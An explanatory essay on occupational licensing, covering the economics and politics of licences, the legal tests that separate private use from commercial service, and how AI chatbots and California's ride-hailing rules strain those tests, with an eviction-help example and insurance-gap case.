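# When Capable AI Lets Individuals Run Services Once Reserved for Licensed Firms

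## What a licence is for, and why it is often attached to a firm

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law forbids to people who lack it. In the United States and most other countries, nobody may practise medicine, represent clients in court, carry passengers for hire or manage other people's investments without one. Licensing laws mostly govern what people do for others. Someone who treats their own cold, drafts their own will or picks up a sister from the airport needs no professional licence, because that is personal use. Serving other people in these fields, usually for payment, is commercial operation and requires a licence.

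That division was fairly easy to enforce when serving strangers took either years of training or a company with staff and equipment. General-purpose AI makes it harder, because one person with a self-driving car, a chatbot or a trading agent (software that chooses and places trades) can now do much of what once took a firm or a trained professional. How much this matters depends on what licences are for and whom regulators have relied on to make them work.

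### Licences and weaker rules

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) defines an occupational licence as a government credential that gives a worker legal authority to do a specific job, usually after an examination or other proof of competence. State certification is weaker. It protects a job title, so anyone may do the work but only people who have met the standard may use the title. Registration is compulsory, but the worker only has to notify the state and needs no qualification.

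A credential's official name doesn't reliably show whether it is a licence. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) warns that many "certified" occupations are closed to anyone without the certificate, which makes the certificate a licence. The useful test is whether it is illegal to do the work without the credential.

A licence can attach to a person, a firm or an activity. A doctor's licence attaches to the person, who keeps it when moving to another hospital and can lose it for misconduct. A firm licence belongs to a company, such as a taxi operator or a stockbroker, which then answers for its workers, vehicles or accounts. The company can grow without seeking permission again. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* gives the example of an American trucking firm, which could add trucks under its existing licence. Some trades, such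 as stockbroking, require both the firm and its salespeople to be licensed.

Both depend on a definition of the activity. A state lists in statute the tasks that make up a profession and reserves them for licence holders, as the National Registry of EMTs' *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure* explains. Such lists can cover people who don't realise they belong to the profession. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gives an example in Marketplace's interview *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Until recently, Tennessee licensed alarm installers. A programmer there sold schools and hospitals a face-recognition system to spot known sex offenders at the door, and the alarm installers' board decided that this was close enough to an alarm to need a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and according to the programmer,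 the delay put an end to the business. The board also pursued someone who had installed a neighbour's doorbell camera.

### The case for licensing

The economic argument for licensing starts with buyers who cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. Suppose half the electricians who wire houses do good work, which is worth $300 to the customer and costs $220 to provide, while the other half do poor work, which is worth $100 and costs $60. Customers who cannot tell the two apart will pay no more than the average value, $200. At that price the good electricians lose $20 on every job, so they leave. Customers then learn that only poor work remains and offer $100 or less. The market loses the $80 of value that each good job would have created for buyer and seller to share.

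Economists call this a market for lemons, a term George Akerlof took from the American slang for a bad used car. In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that the decline in quality is general wherever sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard raises welfare in a number of cases, though it is seldom the best possible remedy. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, agreed that lemons markets are general but found that a minimum standard may or may not help, so a lemons market does not by itself justify a licence.

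The wiring example shows why. Barring poor electricians lets good ones come back and charge up to $300, but a household that would have settled for the $100 job goes without. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, models a licence as a compulsory minimum of training, which reduces the temptation to skimp on quality. Licensing tends to help customers who care a great deal about quality, at the expense of those who do not. It can raise the total benefit when customers cannot see how well trained a seller is, but when they can, it leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. Under certification, sellers in the model may train far more than the work needs in order to impress customers.

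Unsafe services can also harm people who didn't buy them. A taxi with worn brakes may hit a cyclist. Certification does little for the cyclist, because it works by informing the passenger, who may be content with a cheap ride in a bad car. Harm to strangers is therefore a better argument for a compulsory licence than customers' ignorance is.

### The case against

Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. An industry with political influence could ask for cash, but new firms would enter to share the subsidy. Control over entry keeps the gain with existing firms. The public does not resist because each customer loses only a little and would spend more than that finding out. Under federal licensing, the number of interstate motor carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled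 grew greatly. Stigler's evidence on occupations was weaker. He tested whether American states licensed a trade earlier when it was larger or more concentrated in cities, and he admitted that more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant.

Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, had already argued that certification meets nearly every argument for licensing that comes from outside the trade. Customers who lack information can be given it and left to choose, and if certified practitioners abuse their position, the price gap will send customers to uncertified ones. Friedman also described how people in a trade press for registration to become certification and for certification to become a licence, after which those shut out move to other work and lose interest in repeal. His main example was medicine, where the American Medical Association (AMA) approved the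 medical schools from which a doctor had to graduate. After 1933 many physicians fled Germany and Austria, yet the United States admitted the same number of foreign-trained doctors to practise in the next five years as in the previous five. Friedman's remedy protects customers better than it protects third parties such as the cyclist. For anyone harmed, he would have relied on practitioners' legal and financial responsibility for fraud and negligence, which assumes that they can pay.

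Allensworth's book, *The Licensing Racket* (2025), makes a recent version of this complaint. More than 1,500 boards set licensing requirements in the United States, and most of their members are volunteers from the industry they regulate. According to the Archbridge Institute's *Book Review*, her research included regular attendance at board meetings and interviews with more than 180 people across 28 professions, mostly in Tennessee, so it is a close study of one state and not a national measurement. Allensworth does not want to abolish licences. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, she thinks they make sense for dangerous work that calls for professional judgement, and would put more outsiders on the boards or hand their powers to the state government.

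### How licensing spread in the United States

Early American licences had little legal force. Private medical societies licensed physicians, and a doctor without their approval broke no law but could not sue a patient for an unpaid fee. Modern statutes, which set minimum qualifications and have a state board to enforce them, began in the late nineteenth century with medicine and law. Carollo and colleagues coded the laws of 48 states for more than 250 occupations and found that licensing covered about 6% of workers in 1950 and covers about 23% now. If states had passed no new licensing laws after 1950, growth in the occupations that already needed a licence would still have raised the share to 12%. The number of new licensing laws peaked in the early 1970s.

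These data allow a fairer trial of the two theories than Stigler could give them. Carollo and colleagues start from a model in which a politician picks the set of policies *p* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ *b*(*p*) + ψ*W*(*p*)

Here *b* is the support each professional association offers for a policy, *W* is public welfare, and ψ is the weight the politician gives to public welfare. In effect, people in an organised occupation count for 1 + ψ and everyone else counts for ψ. If ψ is 1, an organised accountant counts twice as much as a client. Associations then get standards that are too high whenever the licence costs their members less than it would cost the average worker. This is usually the case, because new laws tend to exempt people already in the trade from some requirements.

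There is evidence for both sides. Occupations are more likely to need a licence if errors have serious consequences, the tasks are complex, or the work involves close contact with customers. An increase of one standard deviation in any of these three is associated with a rise of seven to nine percentage points in the chance that a state regulates the occupation. States have tended to license work that is both risky and complex, certify work that is complex but not risky, and register work that is risky but not complex. That is roughly what a legislature acting in the public interest would do, though barbering, which every state licenses, is an apparent exception. But in a sample of nine large occupations, the chance of regulation also rises by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. Some associations may have formed because a law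 was already in prospect, so this rise may overstate their influence. Occupations that faced more competition from immigrants in the early twentieth century were also more likely to become regulated, and that result is harder to explain away.

Friedman's ratchet is clear in the data. States eventually turned more than half of their certification and registration rules into licences, and they permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the policies recorded. Many of the repeals were in trades that had almost vanished, such as horseshoeing and watchmaking. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts that Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, later judged that the theory fits trucking and occupational licences but does not easily explain the health, safety and environmental rules that multiplied from the 1970s. Given this history, legislatures seem unlikely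 to drop a licence merely because a machine has made the work easy.

### What a firm gives a regulator

Apart from the dispute over motives, attaching a licence to a firm makes it easier for a regulator with a small staff to enforce. Officials cannot watch every taxi ride or share trade, and a company makes up for part of that. It insures all its cars together, so an injured cyclist has someone to claim from and the insurer has a reason to ask about the drivers. It keeps records to pay staff and bill customers, and an official can demand to see them. It can train its workers to a standard the regulator sets. It also has an address and assets to lose, whereas a fine large enough to worry a fleet owner may be more than a lone driver can pay.

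Some invented numbers show how much the address alone helps an inspector. Suppose a city has 1,000 taxis, split evenly among five fleets, and one inspector who can make 200 visits a year. On each visit to a depot the inspector can check five cars and read the maintenance log, so 200 visits are enough to check every car once a year. The inspector could manage with far fewer. If a fleet neglects the brakes on one car in ten, a visit that checks five cars at random will miss all the bad ones about 59% of the time. Five such visits will miss them all only about 7% of the time (0.59 to the fifth power). Making five visits to each fleet takes 25 visits, which leaves 175 for other work.

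If 1,000 people instead own one car each, an inspector who makes 200 visits a year sees 200 cars, and 800 owners get no visit. Checking every car annually would take five inspectors. If skipping brake maintenance saves an owner $600 a year and one owner in five is visited, the fine has to exceed $3,000 for maintenance to be the cheaper choice. If every car were checked each year, any fine over $600 would be enough. An order to repair bad brakes also fixes only one car, while the same order to a fleet could fix 200.

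The example makes fleets look somewhat better than they are. A manager who knows the inspector's habits can put the best cars at the front of the depot, and one bad maintenance policy leaves 200 cars in poor condition at once. Concentration also has a political drawback. Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can invest in a campaign for legislation, and five fleet owners can easily meet to discuss how to keep out a sixth. Inspection and lobbying are both harder when a service is spread across households. Stigler's examples of competition that an industry could hardly hope to control were domestic servants and private car-pooling, which took customers from the bus lines.

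### Law and medicine run the other way

In law and medicine, governments license individuals and often forbid ordinary companies to practise. Many American states bar business corporations from employing doctors to treat patients, usually with exceptions for bodies such as hospitals, and nearly all forbid non-lawyers to own a share of a law firm. Defenders of these bans argue that outside owners would pursue profit at the expense of patients or clients, and that professionals should be personally responsible for their judgements.

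The bans also protect an established way of working. Friedman complained that the AMA had used its control over licensing and hospital posts to hold back group practice and prepaid medical plans. He argued that nobody could know whether independent doctors, groups or corporations gave better care until all of them were free to try. The US Justice Department helped group practice survive in the District of Columbia by prosecuting the AMA under federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1943.

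When there is no firm to inspect, a regulator's power over a doctor or lawyer comes from the licence. A surgeon who loses it loses most of the value of a decade or more of training, regardless of wealth. Someone with no licence who uses a chatbot to write contracts for other people has no such investment to lose, and probably no office or staff either. In the Marketplace interview, Allensworth says that a bar association facing such a contract would find it "hard to know who to sue", since the author might be the person who typed the request or the company that built the chatbot.

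## Where the law separates private use from running a service

A bar association has to decide whether anybody needed a licence before it works out whom to sue over a contract that someone wrote with a chatbot. American statutes and courts decide this with a few tests, which they combine differently in each field. The tests concern payment, acting for another person, presenting oneself as a provider, giving advice on one person's facts, controlling another person's money, and scale.

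### The six tests

Payment is the easiest to observe. Under the California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code section 5360*, anyone who carries passengers by motor vehicle for compensation is a carrier unless an exemption applies. The exemptions allow some private arrangements, such as colleagues sharing a car to work, or a vanpool owner recovering the vehicle's actual costs, so long as profit is not the main purpose. Vehicles that carry passengers on a "noncommercial enterprise basis" are also exempt, but the California Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC (2013), reads this as meaning tax-exempt non-profit organisations.

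In law and medicine, free help can also require a licence. The North Carolina General Assembly's *"Practice law" defined* covers any legal service for another person, "with or without compensation". Under the Tennessee Courts' *UPL Statutes* (unauthorized practice of law), advising someone about the law requires a licence only if the adviser receives something of value, but drawing up court papers as someone's representative requires one even when the help is free. California's ban on unlicensed medicine, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*, applies to anyone who diagnoses or treats any condition "of any person", whether or not they are paid.

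In all four fields, the legal line depends on whether one person is acting for another, although family care gets some protection. California's *Business and Professions Code section 2058* exempts emergencies and the "domestic administration of family remedies", so a parent may treat a child's fever.

Presenting oneself to the public as a practitioner ("holding out") can be an offence before any work takes place. In California, advertising as a practitioner of medicine without a certificate is illegal. In Tennessee, posing as a lawyer is a felony, while practising law without a licence is only a misdemeanour.

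The law's main test is whether advice is tailored to one person's facts. Anyone may explain in general how evictions work, but only a lawyer may apply the rules to a particular tenant's case. A similar test applies to futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of those markets, exempted some advisers from registration in its *Exemption From Registration as a Commodity Trading Advisor* (2000). According to the Federal Register (2007), advisers qualify if they neither manage clients' accounts nor tailor their advice to particular clients' positions. Control over another person's money is therefore a separate test from tailored advice.

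Few statutes draw this line by scale. The CFTC's *Industry Oversight* describes another exemption, for someone who has advised no more than 15 people in the past 12 months and does not hold themselves out to the public as a futures adviser. In California, a balloonist who sells no more than 30 passenger rides a year may drive the passengers back to the launch site without a carrier's permit, provided the vehicle is insured and the return trips total no more than 300 miles a year.

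The U.S. Code defines an investment adviser as someone who, for compensation, engages in the business of advising others about securities, such as shares and bonds. Whether someone is in that business depends partly on whether they present themselves as an adviser, receive special payment for advice, and regularly give specific advice, according to *Investment Adviser Status Questions* (Kirsch and Hanna, 2012).

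| Test | Rides (California) | Law (differs by state) | Medicine (California) | Trading advice (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Required | Not required in North Carolina; required for advice in Tennessee, but not for court papers | Not required | Required for securities advisers |
| Acting for another person | Required | Required | Required, with an exemption for family remedies | Required |
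| Holding out | Not part of the definition | A separate offence in Tennessee | Enough by itself | Rules out the 15-person futures exemption |
| Advice fitted to one person | Does not apply | The main test | Part of diagnosing and prescribing | Rules out one futures exemption |
| Control over another's money | Does not apply | Not a usual test | Does not apply | Rules out the same futures exemption |
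| Scale | A few narrow exemptions | Not a usual test | Not a test | 15 people in 12 months for futures |
| Matching private freedom | Driving oneself | Representing oneself in court | Caring for oneself | Trading one's own account |

### Why the tests worked

The harm an unlicensed service can do grows with the number of people it serves, but most of these laws do not use that number to separate private use from running a service. Legislatures had little need for such a test, because the skill, time and money required limited how many people anyone could help privately.

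Suppose a volunteer helps tenants with eviction notices and spends six hours on each, learning the rules, reading the lease and checking the court file. With ten free hours a week, the volunteer can help fewer than 90 tenants a year and would need nearly six years to help 500. To work faster, the volunteer would have to give up paid work and charge tenants, then advertise for clients and eventually hire staff. By the time someone served hundreds of strangers, they would usually have met several of the tests and become a firm. Payments and advertisements also leave evidence, which helped regulators who could not listen to private conversations.

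Rides and trading had similar limits. A driver had to spend as much time on a stranger's ride as the stranger did, and few people would do that all day for nothing. Managing a friend's investments took time and attention, so a person with a job could look after only a few accounts.

If a chatbot cuts the six hours to ten minutes, the same volunteer can help 500 tenants in about 83 hours, or some eight weeks of spare time. If tenants type their details into a website that passes them to the chatbot, the volunteer's time hardly rises with the number of tenants. The volunteer needs no wage or staff, and no advertising if tenants share the link. Demand may also grow. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, point out that people also use AI for work they would otherwise have gone without, such as translations they would never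 have hired a translator to do.

### Four arrangements that strain the tests

In self-service, a person uses AI for their own affairs. Many people already do without a professional. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people filing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since the release of ChatGPT. Self-service makes the test of acting for another person harder to apply, because the user legally acts alone but much of the judgement may come from a company's product.

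Legal tests based on payment, holding out to the public and scale fit one-person services poorly, because an individual can now reach hundreds of people without charging or advertising. A limit on the number of clients can also fail to reflect how much money is at stake. For example, someone who runs a trading agent in the futures accounts of 15 rich friends stays within the CFTC's client limit. Some market regulators also count how fast an account sends orders.

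When people supply their own machines to a service, it is hard to tell who is providing it. The owner of a self-driving car may be asleep while it carries a stranger for a platform. California's definition of a carrier covers people engaged in transport for compensation, so a driverless service still needs a licence. But the definition could fit either the owner or the platform, since both take a share of the fare. The exemption for shared commutes fits badly, because it requires the ride to be incidental to "another purpose of the driver", and an empty car has no driver. Texas ties its permit for driverless cars to commercial use, which leaves the owner's role unsettled.

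The test of fitted advice is hard to apply to an AI provider, because a chatbot reaches as many people as a bestseller but gives each of them a different answer. In a lawsuit brought by the insurer Nippon Life, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person who could practise law. An AI company also could not simply apply for a doctor's licence in California, because the state bans the corporate practice of medicine. The Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine* includes guidance on the ban.

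### One eviction notice, then 500

Suppose a tenant, Rosa, receives an eviction notice. She photographs it, asks a chatbot whether the landlord gave enough time, and has the chatbot draft a request for a hearing. Rosa needs no licence, because she is representing herself. The AI provider's position is less certain, because it has no licence and its chatbot has applied the law to her facts.

Rosa then does the same for a neighbour, free of charge, and tells him his notice is defective. In North Carolina she has performed a legal service for another person and needs a licence. In Tennessee she does not need one for unpaid advice, though she might if she also drafted his answer to the court. If the neighbour borrows her phone and types in his own dates, he is using self-service, even though the chatbot's reply may be identical.

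New York would also require a licence, a rule that the non-profit Upsolve has challenged in court. Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to advise people facing debt-collection suits, who can answer on a one-page state form. A volunteer could face up to four years in jail, according to *Upsolve v. Letitia James* by the Institute for Justice, which helped bring the challenge. A federal judge barred the state from enforcing the rule against them. The regional appeals court, the Second Circuit (2025), set that order aside and told the lower court to apply a more lenient standard, intermediate scrutiny. Under it, a state needs an important aim and must not restrict much more speech than that aim requires.

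Judge Lewis Kaplan then ruled for New York, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026). He reasoned that bad advice does most harm when someone gives it to a particular person about a pending case. He also stressed that Upsolve's volunteers would work in an organised setting, with clients signing a user agreement. That argument applies less strongly to a neighbour giving advice at a kitchen table, although New York's rule does not exempt such advice.

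Opponents regard the advice as speech. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Upsolve v. James*, a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute, point out that a volunteer may lawfully discuss how to manage a debt but commits a crime by discussing its legal implications. They want the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which few restrictions on speech survive. Groups representing low-income consumers took opposite sides, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* (2025).

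Later in March 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened the free-speech argument in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, which aims to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that strict scrutiny applies when the ban covers a licensed counsellor who only talks with clients, as Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) reports. A critical commentary, Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, warns that the ruling puts many professional standards for advice in doubt. It is less clear that the ruling helps Rosa, because Colorado restricted which views a licensed person could express in therapy, whereas New York bars unlicensed people from giving individual legal advice whatever their views.

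South Carolina has taken a middle course. In 2024, in *In re South Carolina NAACP Housing Advocate Program*, the state's Supreme Court approved a pilot that lets unlicensed volunteers help tenants facing eviction. Volunteers may confirm that a case exists, explain how to request a hearing and point out common defences, mostly about notice. They must complete 12 hours of training, pass tests and work under lawyers' supervision. The court did not accept unmet need as a sufficient reason for the pilot, although more than 99% of defendants in the state's eviction cases had no lawyer. It also considered that volunteers would not claim to be lawyers, and it thought unpaid helpers were unlikely to go beyond their limits. Rosa helps for free and is honest about her status, but she has neither the training nor a supervisor, so the order would not protect her.

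Next, Rosa charges a second neighbour $50. In Tennessee the fee makes her advice unlawful, and the state could seek a civil penalty of up to $10,000. In North Carolina and New York the law treats her the same as when she worked for free, though an official may be more inclined to act. Supporters of a payment test can borrow the South Carolina court's reasoning to argue that a fee tempts helpers to take on cases they should refer to a lawyer. But charging $50 doesn't make her reading of the notice any more or less accurate.

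Finally, she opens a website that serves 500 strangers. If it only publishes a guide to eviction notices, she probably needs no licence even in New York. Kaplan wrote that Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including the advice on when to raise each defence. If each visitor uploads a notice and gets an assessment, the site gives individual advice 500 times. At $50 each, she would collect $25,000, but Tennessee's maximum penalties would total $5 million if each client counted as one violation.

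Some states allow legal websites and software under certain conditions. After a federal court held in 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and similar documents, amounted to the practice of law, the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a disclaimer, as Escher and colleagues recount. In North Carolina, the State Bar settled a lawsuit with LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, by letting the company register and offer specified services if it met consumer-protection requirements. The legislature then changed the statute, according to the NC Bar Blog. Both compromises predate chatbots that can discuss a customer's case, and it is uncertain how far they would cover Rosa's site.

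### Why information and advice are hard to separate

Legal information describes the law in general, and legal advice applies it to someone's situation. "Landlords in this state must give 14 days' notice" is information, while "Your landlord gave you seven, so ask for a hearing" is advice. The distinction is easy to state but hard to maintain, because the advice follows from the information as soon as the tenant mentions a date. Readers of a book had to apply the law to their situation themselves, which for a long time kept information and advice largely separate. A chatbot applies it for them, usually because they ask it to.

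In 1967 a New York court convicted a non-lawyer over a best-selling guide to estate planning, but a higher court overturned the conviction on free-speech grounds, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* recounts. Interactive forms came closer to the line for unauthorized practice. *In With the Old* (2026), on combining legal-form software with generative AI, predicts that opponents may attack a program as unauthorized practice if it helps litigants compose statements of fact in conversation. Riehl (2024), in *A profession at the crossroads*, questions whether the line still makes sense for language models. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, a summary from CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, describes the same problem in medicine and finance.

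Escher and colleagues tried to apply the line consistently by turning 65 court decisions on unauthorized practice into scripted conversations and running them on 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026. They classed 58.4% of the replies as legal advice, with rates for single models from 20.3% to 88.5%. The scripts contained requests for the kind of help that courts had reserved for lawyers, so these figures measure how readily chatbots give legal advice when asked, not how often ordinary users receive it.

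The labelling also tested how consistently the distinction could be applied. Two of the researchers who had designed the scripts separately judged 102 replies against written criteria for each case. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but means they disagreed on a fair number of replies. A language model then labelled all 26,910 replies. Its agreement with each researcher was about 0.6, so the overall rate is approximate.

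Twenty-one of the 23 models also gave legal advice more often when the script named the user's state, with a median rise of 4.4 percentage points. This is hard to avoid in a useful answer, since the length of an eviction notice depends on the state.

Company policy may matter more. Anthropic's 2023 principles for its Claude models included an instruction to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice, which Anthropic dropped in the 2026 version. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. The two models differ in other ways, including size and price, so the new policy may explain only part of the gap.

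## How ride-hailing brought private cars under a licence held by the platform

About a decade before chatbots began answering legal questions, smartphone apps strained the rules for carrying passengers in a similar way. Anyone with a car could find paying passengers without owning a taxi or employing a dispatcher. California responded by licensing the companies that ran the apps and letting private drivers work under their permits. Nearly every other American state later passed a similar law.

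### Taxis, limousines and private cars

Before ride-hailing apps, California recognised three kinds of paid passenger transport. Cities and counties regulated taxis, while the CPUC regulated charter-party carriers, such as limousines, and passenger-stage companies, such as airport shuttles.

Only taxis could pick up people who hailed them on the street, and cities limited the number of taxis. San Francisco had 1,900 medallions, each a permit for one cab, for more than 825,000 people, according to Kelly's *Closing the App Gap with Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies* (2014). The city also set taxi fares. In New York, which has capped its cabs since 1937, scarcity had pushed the price of a medallion above $1 million by 2013. Limousine companies faced no such cap but could carry only passengers who booked in advance. They needed a state permit and, for a vehicle with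 seven seats or fewer, at least $750,000 of commercial insurance.

A private driver who wanted to serve strangers had trouble finding them. Taxi drivers and police could see anyone who cruised for passengers, and an advertisement had to give a telephone number. California law required local officials to have an unlicensed taxi operator's telephone disconnected, which made the telephone company a gatekeeper, a third party that can block an unlawful service. The apps solved the problem of finding passengers. By 2014, Kelly reports, between 3,500 and 6,500 people were driving for the apps in San Francisco, at least 1,600 more than the number of taxi medallions in the city.

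### The citations and the settlements

In October 2012 the CPUC ordered several ride-hailing companies to stop operating. The next month it fined Uber, Lyft and SideCar $20,000 each. CPUC (2012) accused them of carrying passengers without proof of liability insurance on file and without workers' compensation insurance for drivers. It also accused them of failing to test drivers for drugs and to enrol them in a state programme that notifies employers of driving offences.

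The companies kept operating. In December the commission began to write rules for them, and in 2013 its staff signed settlements that let all three continue in the meantime, provided each held at least $1 million of extra liability cover per incident. Uber reported in a company post, *CPUC proposed decision paves path forward*, that it had connected hundreds of thousands of people with rides in the five months after its agreement.

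Uber argued that it was a software company, not a transport business, just as Google had not become an electricity utility by offering PowerMeter, a tool that showed households their power use. The CPUC replied in its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) that Google took no money from those households, while Uber collected each fare, kept a share and paid the driver the rest.

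Lyft argued that its passengers made voluntary donations, so nobody was driving for compensation. The commissioners cited their 1965 ruling that even free car rides for a skating rink's customers would count as paid transport, because they brought the rink more business. The commissioners also quoted Lyft's recruitment page, where the company told drivers they could make up to $35 an hour, which was hard to reconcile with the exemption for shared commutes.

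### A permit for the platform

On 19 September 2013, CPUC (2013) announced that companies such as Lyft, SideCar and UberX, Uber's service with private cars, were charter-party carriers. It created a new category for them, the transportation network company, with 28 rules. The company needs a permit, but its drivers do not. The company may not own the cars, so somebody else must supply them. California later wrote separate rules for driverless services. The decision and the CPUC's leaflet for drivers, *Overview of Transportation Network Company (TNC) Regulations* (2016), divide the work as follows.

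| | Platform | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Holds the state permit and pays a third of one percent of its California ride revenue to the commission | Holds an ordinary driving licence, is at least 21 and has a year's driving history |
| Fitness to drive | Checks criminal records first and driving records every quarter, trains drivers, and suspends anyone a passenger reports for drink or drugs | Keeps a record clean enough to pass |
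| Car | Has every car pass a 19-point inspection each year | Displays the company's sign |
| Insurance | Makes sure that $1 million of cover is in place for each incident | Carries personal insurance and shows proof of both policies after a crash |
| Finding passengers | Shows the passenger a photograph of the driver and the car | Takes only rides booked through the app, never street hails |
| Records | Reports rides by postcode, accidents and suspended drivers, and opens its files to inspectors | Shows proof of the booking to an official who asks |

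A driver who breaks these rules commits a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $2,000, three months in jail or both, and each day counts as a new offence.

This arrangement eases the inspector's problem with 1,000 separate car owners. In 2014 the CPUC had six licensed platforms to supervise. By 2025 there were more than 800,000 drivers (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), far too many for state officials to check by hand. Each platform has a list of its drivers and a log of every trip. Unlike a taxi fleet, it does not own or maintain the cars, so it learns the condition of the brakes only from the annual inspection.

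Edward Reiskin (2013), San Francisco's director of transportation, objected in *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations* that the commission was handing the enforcement of critical safety rules to the companies it was supposed to regulate. This arrangement does create a conflict of interest, because a platform earns more when it has more drivers, and the commission depends on the platform's own reports to learn whether the platform has been lenient with them.

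In 2016 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) found Uber's Californian subsidiary in contempt for not handing over data that its 2013 decision required. The CPUC's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) ordered the suspension of the subsidiary's licence, and Uber paid a $7.6 million fine to keep operating. The subsidiary held the licence, and in 2013 the commissioners had left open whether the parent company also needed one. A later proposed ruling, the CPUC's *Decision on Phase III.B. Tracks II and IV Issues*, found that Uber itself was a transportation network company.

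Losing its permit is a greater threat to a platform than an ordinary fine, as losing a licence is to a surgeon. Investors valued Uber at around $18 billion by mid-2014, so the 2012 citation came to roughly a millionth of its value. Staff can still impose no more than $20,000 without the commissioners' approval, according to the CPUC's *Safety Assurance* page. The page lists a citation of that size that Lyft paid in 2026 over a missing sign on a car.

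Taxi associations called the new category deregulation, and they had a point about employment. The commission had fined the companies in 2012 for lacking workers' compensation insurance, but in its 2013 decision it declined to rule on whether drivers were employees, because it saw its job as regulating safety, not business models. Platforms therefore received a firm's licence without a firm's usual duties to its workers. In 2020 voters made drivers independent contractors by passing the ballot measure Proposition 22.

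### When the app is on and the car is empty

The rules also left a gap in insurance cover. An ordinary car policy normally has a "livery exclusion", which lets the insurer refuse a claim if the driver was carrying passengers for money. The 2013 decision was meant to fill this gap with $1 million of cover from the platform while drivers were "providing TNC services", but it did not define when those services began. If a driver had logged in and was waiting for a request, the personal insurer might consider them to be working while the platform considered them off duty.

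On the evening of 31 December 2013, an UberX driver in San Francisco hit a mother and her two children as they crossed the street. The daughter, six-year-old Sofia Liu, died in hospital. The driver told police he had been looking for a passenger on the app. The next day Uber announced that he had not been providing services on its system, and it refused to pay because he had no passenger.

Uber later argued that there had been no gap because the driver's own insurer was willing to pay. That is partly right, since the insurer could have refused. But the driver's policy covered only $30,000, and Kelly puts the family's medical costs alone at $500,000. The family sued Uber. Insurance Journal's *California Legislator Introduces Ridesharing Bill* (2014) reported that the time between logging in and accepting a ride became the main point of dispute between the platforms and the insurance industry.

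The platforms argued that nothing commercial happens until a driver accepts a ride, and that drivers might leave the app on just to get free insurance. Insurers and lawyers for injured people, usually opponents, replied that a driver waiting for work is already working. In June 2014 the commission's president, Michael Peevey, proposed dividing the driver's time into three periods, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2014). The legislature used the same division with lower amounts of cover for waiting time. One version of the bill required $750,000 of cover before a driver was matched with a passenger, which an insurance broker thought would raise the platforms' premiums by 30 to 35%. Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft, Legislature Give Nod to California Rideshare Bill* (2014) reported that by late August the sponsors had cut that to a basic policy plus $200,000, and Uber and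 Lyft had accepted. The law took effect on 1 July 2015.

Suppose a driver logs in at 6 p.m. for an evening's work. The CPUC's current summary of the rules would divide the evening like this:

| Time | What the driver is doing | Period | Minimum liability cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6:00 | Driving home | None | Personal policy |
| 6:00 to 6:25 | Waiting for a request | 1 | $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 per incident and $30,000 for property, plus $200,000 of excess cover |
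| 6:25 to 6:35 | Going to collect a passenger | 2 | $1 million |
| 6:35 to 7:05 | Carrying the passenger | 3 | $1 million |
| 7:05 to 7:30 | Waiting again | 1 | As from 6:00 |
| After 7:30 | Logged off | None | Personal policy |

If the 2015 minimums had applied on the night Sofia died, they would have provided up to $300,000 for the family's injuries. That is ten times what the driver's policy offered, but still well short of the medical bills. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2293* (2014), which set these minimums, does not stop a victim from suing the platform for more.

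Three provisions make the periods workable. First, a personal policy no longer covers a driver who is logged in unless the insurer has expressly agreed, which lets insurers sell policies made for this work. By July 2015 two insurers had such policies approved for the waiting period, according to the California Department of Insurance's *New insurance rules for ride-share companies and drivers take effect today* (2015). Second, the platform's policy must pay without waiting for the personal insurer to refuse. In Colorado, by contrast, the platform paid for crashes before a match only if the driver's own insurer had turned the claim down. Third, after a crash the platform must give insurers the exact times the driver logged on and off.

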